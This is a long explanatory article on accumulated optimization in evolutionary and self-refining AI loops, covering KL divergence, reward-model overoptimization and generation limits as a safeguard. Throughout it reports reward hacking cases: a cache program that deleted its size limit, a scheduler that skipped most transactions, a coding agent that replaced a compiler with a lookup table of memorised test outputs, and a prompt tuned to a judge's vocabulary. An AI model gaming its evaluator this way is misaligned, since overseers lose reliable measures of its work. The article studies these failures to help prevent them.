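# Limiting accumulated optimization in evolutionary and self-refining AI loops

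## Loops that improve by selection, and the scores that steer them

An evolutionary or self-refining AI loop generates candidates, scores them, keeps some, and builds the next candidates from those. The candidates may be computer programs, prompts, essays or the weights of a neural network. Each pass is called a generation, or round, and a run can last for hundreds of them. Researchers have evolved programs this way for decades, but they had to write the mutation rules by hand. A large language model can rewrite the candidates instead, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, showed how much that helps. AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google's cloud in July 2026, according to Google's Anant Nawalgaria.

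The weak point of such a loop is its score, which only approximates what the people running the loop want. Every generation selects on that score again, and enough accumulated selection can produce candidates whose high scores no longer indicate good results.

### Two generations of a scheduling program

Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but they can take a machine back at any moment. After each interruption, the job needs time to set up on a new machine. Someone with a deadline needs a policy for when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price and when to wait. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) searched for such a policy with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The search started from a greedy program, which uses spot instances until another interruption would endanger the deadline. A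 simulator replayed recorded traces of spot availability and scored each program by its savings. A program that missed any deadline was invalid.

Two generations of such a search might go as follows. The edits are ones that the real run found, but the scores are invented.

In the first generation, the software gives a language model the greedy program from its database, along with its score (a 30% saving), and asks for better versions. One new program crashes and another misses a deadline. A third keeps a sliding window of recent spot availability, saves 33%, and goes into the database.

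In generation two, the software picks the 33% program as the parent. The model edits this program to use its existing window to set a safety margin that widens when interruptions have been frequent. The saving rises to 35%. This edit would have made no sense on the greedy program, which kept no record of past interruptions. A program's lineage is the chain of parents that leads to it from the starting program.

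The real run took 400 iterations over five hours and cost less than $20. The window appeared within the first 90 iterations and the adaptive margins by iteration 180. The best program, from iteration 389, also skips spot instances that look unreliable and waits for stable ones. On average, it saved 7% more than the best published policy and 23.8% more than the greedy program.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the general procedure. A database holds every candidate so far with its score s. At each step, a search strategy picks a parent, a language model generates a new candidate x′ from it, and an evaluator returns s(x′) along with logs or error messages. After a fixed number of steps, the loop returns the candidate with the highest s. Nothing in the procedure corrects for a mismatch between s and the goal.

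### What passes from one generation to the next

In a program loop, such as the spot-instance search, each round passes a program or a prompt to the next. The model's weights stay fixed, and only its input text changes. People can read and delete what the loop has built up.

In a text loop, each round passes a draft to the next. The model writes an answer, feedback on it (often from the same model) goes back into the prompt, and the model tries again. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods that Liu and colleagues cite, work this way. The weights stay fixed here too, and everything that has accumulated is in the model's context.

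In a weights loop, the model itself carries over from one round to the next. Training raises the probability of outputs that scored well, and the next round samples from the changed model. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into assistants. The effects of a weights loop are harder to inspect because they are spread across millions or billions of weights, and they can show up on prompts that the loop never used.

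In some systems, earlier selection shapes both the programs and the weights of the model that writes them. SOAR alternates between searching for programs and fine-tuning its model, and ThetaEvolve trains its model with reinforcement learning.

### Scores, goals and exploits

The evaluator is whatever produces the score used for selection. It can be a test suite, a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), a language model acting as judge, or a person. In the spot-instance search, it was the simulator. The true objective is what the people running the loop want, which in that search was lower bills on future jobs that still finish on time.

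An evaluator's range of validity is the set of candidates on which its score still tracks the true objective, and this range can be narrow. When Cheng and colleagues scored candidates on only one pattern of spot availability, the resulting policies did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set.

An exploit is a feature of a candidate that raises the score without serving the true objective. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. They were evolving rules to compress a language model's key-value cache, the working memory that grows with the length of a prompt, by keeping the most useful entries and dropping the rest. One mutation deleted the few characters of code that cut the list of entries to its permitted length, so the program kept everything. Because a full cache does well on test questions, the program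 got a high score without compressing anything. The team then changed the evaluator to reject outputs that break the size rules. The deletion looks accidental, but a random error can become an exploit because selection keeps errors that raise the score.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in the AlphaEvolve documentation, warns of floating-point edge cases and leaked test data. It also advises users to check evaluation times, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer.

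Overoptimization is selection that continues past the point where higher scores go with better results on the true objective. It can happen without a bug. Suppose longer answers are usually better in the examples used to train a reward model. Selecting for length improves answers at first, then produces padding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report seeing this in optimized models, which wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

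A held-out evaluator is one whose scores never influence which candidates survive. For example, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, using a simulator fed with historical snapshots of the workload. Before installing the winning rule across the fleet, they tested it on recent data that the search had not used. The rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind publicly announced the system (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

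Authors use "held-out" more loosely than the definition here. Poudel and colleagues use it for a second-stage test that makes up 75% of the score in their archive, so by our definition that test is part of the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues ran the search on 30% of the traces and reported results on the full set, which by that description includes that 30%.

### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

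Researchers need a measure of how much optimization a model has undergone. The usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs, and compares the current policy π with the base model π₀, the model as it stood before the loop began:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

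The sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a base model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and after training it says "yes" with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. It would be 0 for an unchanged model and ln 2, about 0.69, for one that always says "yes". Making a rare output common produces a larger divergence, about 4.5 nats if "yes" rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The divergence measures only distance from the base model, so it could also be 0.37 nats if training had made the answer worse.

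The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the software returns the top one. No weights change, but the whole procedure acts like a new policy that favors high-scoring answers, and its divergence from the base model has an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence formula follows from ranking each possible answer by its percentile u in the base model's score distribution, from 0 to 1. A single sample's percentile is uniformly distributed, while the percentile of the best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Assuming no ties, averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula. The divergence is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n needs many samples to move far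 from the base model.

### The gold-model experiment

People had often noticed overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it properly would have taken a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as the true score. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher, and the team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for the outputs.

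The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero, no better than the starting model, at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) and returns to zero at d = 5 (25 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gently. Its formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

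The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of divergence, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so one could optimize harder against them before the true score began to fall. A larger policy made less difference than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

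Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold model's score mainly to optimization moving the answers away from the ones the proxy was trained on. The proxy's scores for these new answers stop tracking the gold model's. In the terms used here, the policy leaves the evaluator's range of validity. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy still raises the true score, only by less than it raises the proxy. With equal variances, half of any gain on the proxy is real.

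The experiment has limits that matter for longer loops. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a figure in nats means little without the method that produced it. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and the experiment did not measure how its preferences differ from theirs. The models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate their evaluator deliberately, and the paper cautions that its curves may no longer hold once models can.

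Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it qualitatively with openly available models, and also repeated the experiment with 25% of the preference labels wrong, to mimic disagreement among human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's verdicts as the true score, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

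The 2022 experiment showed that more preference labels help, but found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, further divergence does not raise this gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

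They tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape.

None of these studies evolved programs. When a loop evolves programs, deleting one line can suddenly raise the score, as in the cache example, so there is no reason to expect a smooth curve with a predictable peak.

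### Five safeguards

Developers can try to keep a loop within its evaluator's range of validity in five ways:

- A generation limit stops the loop after a set number of rounds.
- A whole-run KL budget caps the divergence between the current policy and the base model, counted over all rounds.
- A policy reset discards the trained weights and starts the next round from the base model.
- Held-out evaluators score candidates without affecting which ones survive, while rotated evaluators take turns at deciding selection or give way to new ones.
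- A review checkpoint halts the loop on a schedule until people have inspected what it has produced.

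## How selection adds up over generations

Accumulated optimization is the total selection pressure that earlier generations have built into a candidate. Measuring it requires estimating what the candidate would have looked like without selection.

### The same lineage without selection

In population genetics, mutation and chance change a population even when no variant has an advantage, so a changed genome is not in itself evidence of selection. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, therefore compare the distribution of genomes after a population evolves under selection with the distribution it would have after the same number of generations without selection. They measure the information that selection has accumulated as the KL divergence between the two, in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

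The same definition applies to AI loops. Suppose a loop runs many times from the same starting program, and P is the distribution of its final candidates. Q is the distribution when the software keeps a random candidate in every generation instead of the highest-scoring one, with nothing else changed. The accumulated optimization is KL(P ‖ Q).

Comparing the final candidate with the starting program would overstate the effect of selection. A language model that rewrites a program thirty times will change it a good deal even without selection, and this drift appears in both P and Q.

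Running time and high scores are both poor guides to accumulated optimization. A loop that keeps random candidates can run for a month and accumulate nothing. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had a model rewrite a prompt for a date-conversion task without showing it any errors, and the new prompt was 100% accurate on held-out cases because the model already knew how to convert dates.

### One round of 240 or thirty rounds of eight

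Best-of-n sampling shows that the number of candidates is also misleading. The earlier formula for its divergence is exact only when no two samples tie, and language models sometimes write the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound, KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. With any number of samples, selection can at most make 1 certain, which takes 0.69 nats, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, but the value given by the formula keeps growing with n. The bound is nearly exact when every output is very unlikely, as with long programs.

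Selecting the best of 240 candidates in a single round applies at most ln 240 − 239/240, or about 4.5 nats, of optimization. The same 240 candidates can instead be split into thirty generations of eight, with each new generation produced from the best candidate of the previous one. Each generation then adds at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, for a total of up to 36. A single round would need about 13 quadrillion candidates to reach the same bound.

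| Generations | Candidates in each | Most nats possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 |
| 30 | 8 | 36 |
| 48 | 5 | 39 |
| 120 | 2 | 23 |
| 240 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has the most generations but no selection, because the loop generates one candidate at a time and always keeps it. Real loops usually consider the parent alongside its children when selecting, and many also pick the parent from a database by score. The best-of-n formula doesn't cover those choices, but picking one of m options adds at most ln m nats.

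The steps add up because of the chain rule for KL divergence. The probability of a whole lineage is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm in the KL formula turns the product into a sum. One can split the same total in two ways:

sum of the steps = KL(whole lineage) = KL(final candidate) + KL(path, given the final candidate)

Each step's contribution measures how differently selection and chance would pick the next candidate, given everything before it. The last term measures how much selection changed the route in ways that don't show in the result. It can't be negative, so the sum of the steps' contributions is an upper bound on the accumulated optimization. Beirami and colleagues use the same argument for text that a model writes in blocks, keeping the best of n versions of each block before writing the next. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

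How close a loop comes to 36 nats depends on what the candidates inherit. If the model ignores the parent and writes a new program every round, the first 29 rounds have no effect on the final program, which carries only the last round's 1.2 nats. If the final program still contains all thirty winning edits in a recognizable order, its text determines the whole path, so the last term is zero and the bound is exact.

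Selection can also maintain accumulated information without adding to it. In the simulations by Hledík and colleagues, the accumulated information eventually levels off, but selection continues in every generation to remove new harmful mutations. Loops that evolve programs waste effort in a similar way. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs and found that about 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

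### Accumulation without harm

A large amount of accumulated optimization can be harmless. Suppose each candidate has a true quality and an error, and its score is the sum of the two. A child inherits both from its parent, and the model's edit then adds a random amount to each. The two amounts are independent and follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In each generation, the loop produces eight children and keeps the highest-scoring one.

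The winner scores 2.0 points above its parent on average, and half of that gain is a real improvement in quality, as with the noisy proxy described earlier. After thirty generations, the score has risen by 60 points and the quality by 30. A single best-of-240 draw would have raised the score by about 4 points and the quality by about 2.

The share stays at one half however many generations are run, because each generation repeats the same contest. A different distribution would change the share, but the share would still be the same in generation 30 as in generation 1.

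The score becomes a worse estimate of quality, and by the end it is 30 points too high. The gap grows because children inherit the error, as they would if a reward model favored long answers and children inherited their parents' length. If the error were only measurement noise, drawn anew for each child, the winner's luck would not pass to the next generation. Quality would rise just as fast, and the final score would be only about 1 point too high.

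Accumulation does harm only if the relation between score and quality changes along the way. Suppose that from generation 20 on, the error varies three times as much as quality from one edit to the next, and edits that raise the error tend to lower quality (a correlation of −0.5). The score then climbs by 3.8 points per generation, faster than before, while quality falls by 0.27. Over the last ten generations, the score gains 38 points and quality loses almost 3. Each generation still adds 1.2 nats of divergence, so the change can't be detected from the divergence.

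### Leaving the range of validity

In the altered example, candidates from the first twenty generations lie within the evaluator's range of validity, and later ones lie outside it. The evaluator has not changed. It would have given a candidate from generation 25 the same misleading score at the start of the run, but the loop had not yet produced such candidates.

Protein engineers face this problem when they train a model to predict a protein's fitness (its brightness, for example) from its sequence, then search for sequences with high predicted fitness. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) warn of "pathological" regions, where the predictions are attractive but untrustworthy. The search tends to end up there because it favors high predictions, including those that are high only by mistake. Fannjiang and colleagues call the underlying change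 feedback covariate shift, in which the training data determine which new sequences the search proposes, but the true fitness of any given sequence stays the same.

They analyzed a single round of this. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the definition to many rounds, as multistep feedback covariate shift. With X for a candidate and Y for its true quality, step t works as follows:

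- X comes from a distribution that may depend on all the candidates and results before step t.
- Y comes from a distribution that depends only on X and is the same at every step.

A loop that selects on a fixed evaluator fits this definition. It changes which candidates reach the evaluator, and each round's change builds on the last. If people's goals changed during the run, the loop would no longer meet the definition's second condition.

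Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly such a shift undermines a model's estimates of its own error. They simulated protein design with a library of fluorescent proteins whose fitness was known. A model trained on 32 random sequences predicted the fitness of the rest. Each step of the simulation favored sequences with high predictions when picking a new one, then measured it and retrained the model. Every prediction came with an interval that should contain the true value at a set rate, such as 90% of the time.

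Standard intervals missed their target rate within five steps. Intervals that allowed for one round of feedback missed it at steps two, three and four. Intervals that allowed for several rounds met it, but when the predictor was a neural network they were sometimes infinitely wide and therefore useless. Prinster and colleagues got finite intervals that met the target by limiting how strongly the search could favor high predictions.

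Their correction requires the probability that the search would pick each candidate, which is easy to calculate for a fixed library and much harder for a language model writing programs. The simulation also measured the true fitness of every sequence it picked. A loop that never checks its candidates against the true objective lacks the data to correct its evaluator this way.

### How much real loops accumulate

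The figure of 36 nats is an upper bound, and real loops may stay far below it. One way to test this is to compare them with independent sampling, where nothing passes from one candidate to the next.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* with 600 logged runs of 200 iterations each. They ran three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) forty times on each of five tasks. For comparison, they had the same model write 8,000 programs for each task from the task description alone.

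Earlier comparisons of evolutionary search and independent sampling usually had both methods generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, so an evolved candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent one. Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens. They also reran the programs to remove those that had exploited the scorer.

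Evolution then beat sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs, and on one of those the two were indistinguishable. On the other three pairs, all from the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. That problem asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that this task has a long path of improvement, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt is almost as good.

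Picking the best of 8,000 independent programs applies at most 8 nats of selection. A loop of 200 iterations that each keep either the new program or the old one can accumulate up to 200 × ln 2, or 139 nats. So on four of the five tasks, either the loops accumulated much less selection than they could have, or the extra selection barely improved the score.

The comparison can't separate these two explanations, and it probably understates what evolution can do. The size of the sampling pool limited the budget, so the comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. At that point sampling had nearly stopped improving, while evolution was still getting better. Most of the results also come from one model, GPT-5 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same split on the two mathematical tasks, but results from a third model showed that the size of the advantage varies by model.

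Evolution's one large advantage over sampling came almost entirely from programs that cheated. AdaEvolve scored five times as high as sampling on a task to find a fast schedule for 300 database transactions, but its winning program scheduled only three of them, and the scorer didn't check for the rest. Without this exploit, the advantage was 2%. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the exploit, so selection had spread it as it would a real improvement.

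Yang and Shi's results point the other way. They ran 1,750 short searches for better prompts and small programs, with at most 8 or 12 evaluations each. In half of the design, each step edited the best candidate so far, and in the other half, each step edited the starting candidate. Editing the best candidate raised held-out accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks. The gain was 33 points on the five tasks whose rules the model could learn only from feedback, and about zero on the two it could mostly solve already. Extra tokens don't explain the difference, since the searches that edited the best candidate used fewer tokens on three of those five tasks.

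One of Yang and Shi's follow-up experiments shows the accumulation in the prompt text. The task was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories. The category names appeared only in the feedback, which showed four errors at a time, and Yang and Shi told the model to copy such facts into the prompt. The searches that restarted each time ended with 4 names in the prompt and 32% accuracy, while those that kept the best prompt ended with 11.7 names on average and 86% accuracy.

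Yang and Shi acknowledge that hiding the rules favors methods that accumulate them, but the two studies are compatible. Loops accumulate a lot when each round reveals information the model lacked and the candidate can store it. They accumulate much less when the model could have written a good answer at the start. If the evaluator has a quirk that the model can discover only from its scores, the loop would accumulate exploits as readily as category names.

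### Ways to measure it

Generations are the easiest thing to count, but the count doesn't measure how many candidates competed in each one or whether the later ones mattered. *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion study by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), looked for the best way to divide 8,000 candidates between separate runs and iterations. EvoX needed only 60 of the 200 iterations to reach its best score on a scheduler for language-model servers. A generation count also leaves out the choice between runs. Keeping the best of forty runs adds at most 2.7 nats of optimization without adding a generation. Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs used the exploit of scheduling a single transaction per workload, but picking the highest-scoring run selected that exploit.

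Lineage depth is the number of steps from the starting candidate to the final one, so it excludes branches that died out. It is often small. In the 100-iteration runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the median was 4 or 6, depending on the kind of task. But depth ignores how many other candidates each ancestor beat. Four steps amount to at most 9 nats of optimization if each kept the best of 25 candidates, but less than 1 nat if each kept the best of two.

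KL divergence comes closest to the definition. When a loop trains a model's weights, researchers can estimate it from the probabilities that the old and new models give to sampled outputs. A penalty whose reference point is reset each round measures only the latest step. For program loops, a direct estimate would mean rerunning the whole search many times without selection, and the space of possible programs is too large to compare the results in full. Hledík and colleagues face the same problem with genomes, and get a lower bound by comparing a single trait with and without selection. The same method would work for a trait of programs, such as their length.

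Small changes can also add up to a large total that is easy to miss. In one simulation, selection shifted each of 1,000 sites in a genome by only about 0.09 bits, for a total of 88 bits (61 nats).

Even a perfect KL estimate describes a whole population, so it can't show how much selection lies behind one particular candidate. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, a 2025 critique of the genetic measure, makes this point and also criticizes the divergence for depending on direction. In the yes-or-no example, swapping the two distributions changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51 nats.

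The more practical problem is that nats are a poor measure of harm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the true reward lies between 0 and R, selection can raise its average by at most R√(KL/2). The inequality behind this result also limits how far selection can lower the average, by the same amount. But at 2 nats the limit equals the whole range of the reward, so beyond that it rules out nothing. Resampling until an output has a feature that occurs with probability p takes ln(1/p) nats, by a formula that Beirami and colleagues derive, so selecting for an exploit that occurs in one output in a thousand takes only 6.9 nats.

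Counting evaluator queries is useful because repeated use of a fixed test lets candidates adapt to it. But the 240 queries in the table could amount to anything from 0 to 39 nats of selection. The count also ignores how much each answer reveals. In Yang and Shi's experiments, searches that always restarted, with the same cap of 8 or 12 evaluations, reached 63% accuracy when the model saw the first four errors and 79% when it saw a summary of all the errors with correct answers.

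Only the gap between the selection score and a held-out score, among these measures, bears directly on harm. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs evolved for programming contests on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

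The gap can grow without harm, though. In the example with inherited error, it reached 30 points while quality rose in every generation, so the important sign is a fall in the held-out score itself. The gap can also stay small when something is wrong, because a held-out test can miss the same errors as the evaluator. Testing on new transactions would not have exposed the program that skipped almost all of them, as long as the scorer still failed to count how many were processed.

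## Limits on the number of generations

The simplest way to limit accumulated optimization is to stop the loop after a fixed number of generations. This takes only a counter and doesn't require knowing how the evaluator might fail.

The argument for a cap has three premises:

- Selection pressure grows with the number of generations.
- Exploits appear late, once selection has moved the candidates out of the evaluator's range of validity.
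- Real improvements come early.

If all of this is true, a loop that stops partway keeps most of the improvement and avoids most of the exploits. But if exploits appear as early as improvements do, a cap on generations can't prevent the exploits without also losing the improvements.

### Generations and selection pressure

A generation limit caps selection pressure only if the number of candidates per generation is also fixed. Thirty generations of eight candidates allow up to 36 nats, while thirty generations of eighty allow up to 102.

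Many generations also add nothing to the final program. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analyzed, the winning lineage had only four to six steps, so about 95 of the 100 iterations produced programs outside that lineage. In 118 of the 121 runs, the share of new lines of code that restored deleted ones also rose over time, and a deleted line typically came back after five iterations.

Identical settings can produce very different runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes ten runs of a greedy search, which always edits the best program so far and accepts a new one only if it scores higher. Scores rose smoothly in some runs, but in others they stopped improving early and stayed low for the rest of the budget. Both kinds of run had the same generation count, so the count is a poor guide to how selection has affected a particular program.

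### Essays graded by their own author

Some early evidence on when exploits appear comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model revised 23 personal essays from college applications. In each of five rounds, the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments as the judge, then rewrote the essay in response as the author. The team also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the drafts with the same rubric. Three of them graded each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same sequence of revisions.

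When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the original essays roughly matched those of human graders, but it rated the revised drafts much higher than people did. In the last round, human scores fell while GPT-3.5's did not. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both GPT-3.5 and the human graders. For depth, detail and style, human scores leveled off after one round or fell in the last few. A limit of one or two rounds would have kept most of the improvement.

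However, whether the author and the judge saw the same history mattered more than how long that history was. Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge grade each draft without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. They then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

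GPT-4 also scored its essays too high, but human scores for them rose in the later rounds. A cap chosen for GPT-3.5 would have stopped GPT-4 while its essays were still improving. Both models are now old, so the exact timing is weak evidence about current ones.

This loop wrote one draft per round and always kept it, so selection was zero under the best-of-n formula. The pressure came through the judge's comments instead. Limiting the number of rounds restricts that kind of pressure, but limiting the number of candidates per round would not.

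### Coding agents on long tasks

There is much more evidence about loops that write programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has a written specification, a test suite the agent can see, and a hidden test suite. The search uses results from the visible tests to choose between programs. It doesn't use the hidden tests, so they serve as a held-out evaluator.

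In a database task, for example, the visible tests check commands such as SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and every task's reference solution passes both suites. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

The experiments, about 2,000 in total, used three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) and three search strategies. AIDE grows a tree of programs and expands the most promising one. Linear keeps revising the latest program. Autoresearch also revises in a single chain but keeps the best program so far.

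Visible scores were close to perfect almost everywhere, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were about 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three strategies. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores than stronger ones.

The gap grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21. A cap on generations doesn't address this trend, which comes from how much the agent has to build.

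The results by search step are more relevant to a cap. Zhao and colleagues found that the average gap among the middle half of runs never reached zero. For Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and rose in the later steps. OpenCode had the largest gap for most of the search. The most severe gaps were present throughout and often grew. With Autoresearch, the average was flatter than with the other two strategies but stayed above zero. Longer searches therefore did not close the gap and sometimes widened it, although many runs had a gap from the beginning.

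In the most extreme case, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. An early program was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later program in the same run had no parser or code generator. Codex had compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. The later program looked up its input in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the real compiler.

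Stopping the loop between the two programs would have preserved the real compiler, but the visible scores did not indicate when to stop, because a program scoring 53% appeared to have plenty of room to improve.

Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each command had its own code and did not share information about columns with the others. Zhao and colleagues also added combined tests to the visible suite. This cut the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not do the work even when the tests required it.

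The gap therefore includes inability as well as exploits. A cap on generations protects quality only if later steps lower the hidden score, but the step-by-step curves plot the gap rather than the hidden score.

### Half of the cases by step 10

An earlier version of the same work, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, gives more exact figures on timing. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43 tasks from KernelBench, where agents speed up small GPU programs called kernels, and 10 programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran alone. The hidden measure was the training speed of a full model that used the kernel.

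The team counted a result as reward hacking if the visible measure improved and the hidden one did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that early steps make most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly select exploits. But the share had already reached almost half its step-100 level by step 10, growing by about 2.6 percentage points per step over the first ten steps and by only 0.35 over the next ninety. A loop that keeps its highest-scoring program also keeps any exploit in it, so exploits accumulate even as new ones become less frequent. The definition also counts kernels that leave training speed unchanged, so the rise doesn't show that the programs got worse.

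### Exploits in the first round

Some loops find an exploit almost immediately. Oved and colleagues compared search methods by token use and note that AdaEvolve found its transaction-scheduling exploit early, with few tokens. Extra budget after that did not change its advantage over independent sampling.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system where a single prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi also points out that an exploit can be present before optimization starts, and that optimizing an imperfect score doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. Earlier theoretical work cited by Wahi allows for steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

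In a loop that updates a model's weights, even one round can be too many. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems, with a model judging the answers. In three of five training runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in the first round, while the share that was correct stayed at about 24%. In the other two runs, the judge's pass rate fell slightly. A round can contain many weight updates, so a cap on rounds does little to limit optimization unless it also fixes how much training each round includes.

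How soon an exploit appears depends on how rare it is and how strongly the loop selects. Selecting an exploit that occurs in one in a thousand outputs takes 6.9 nats of optimization, which six generations of eight candidates can supply. The lookup-table compiler needed a more elaborate program, but a single edit could still replace its whole approach.

### When real improvements arrive

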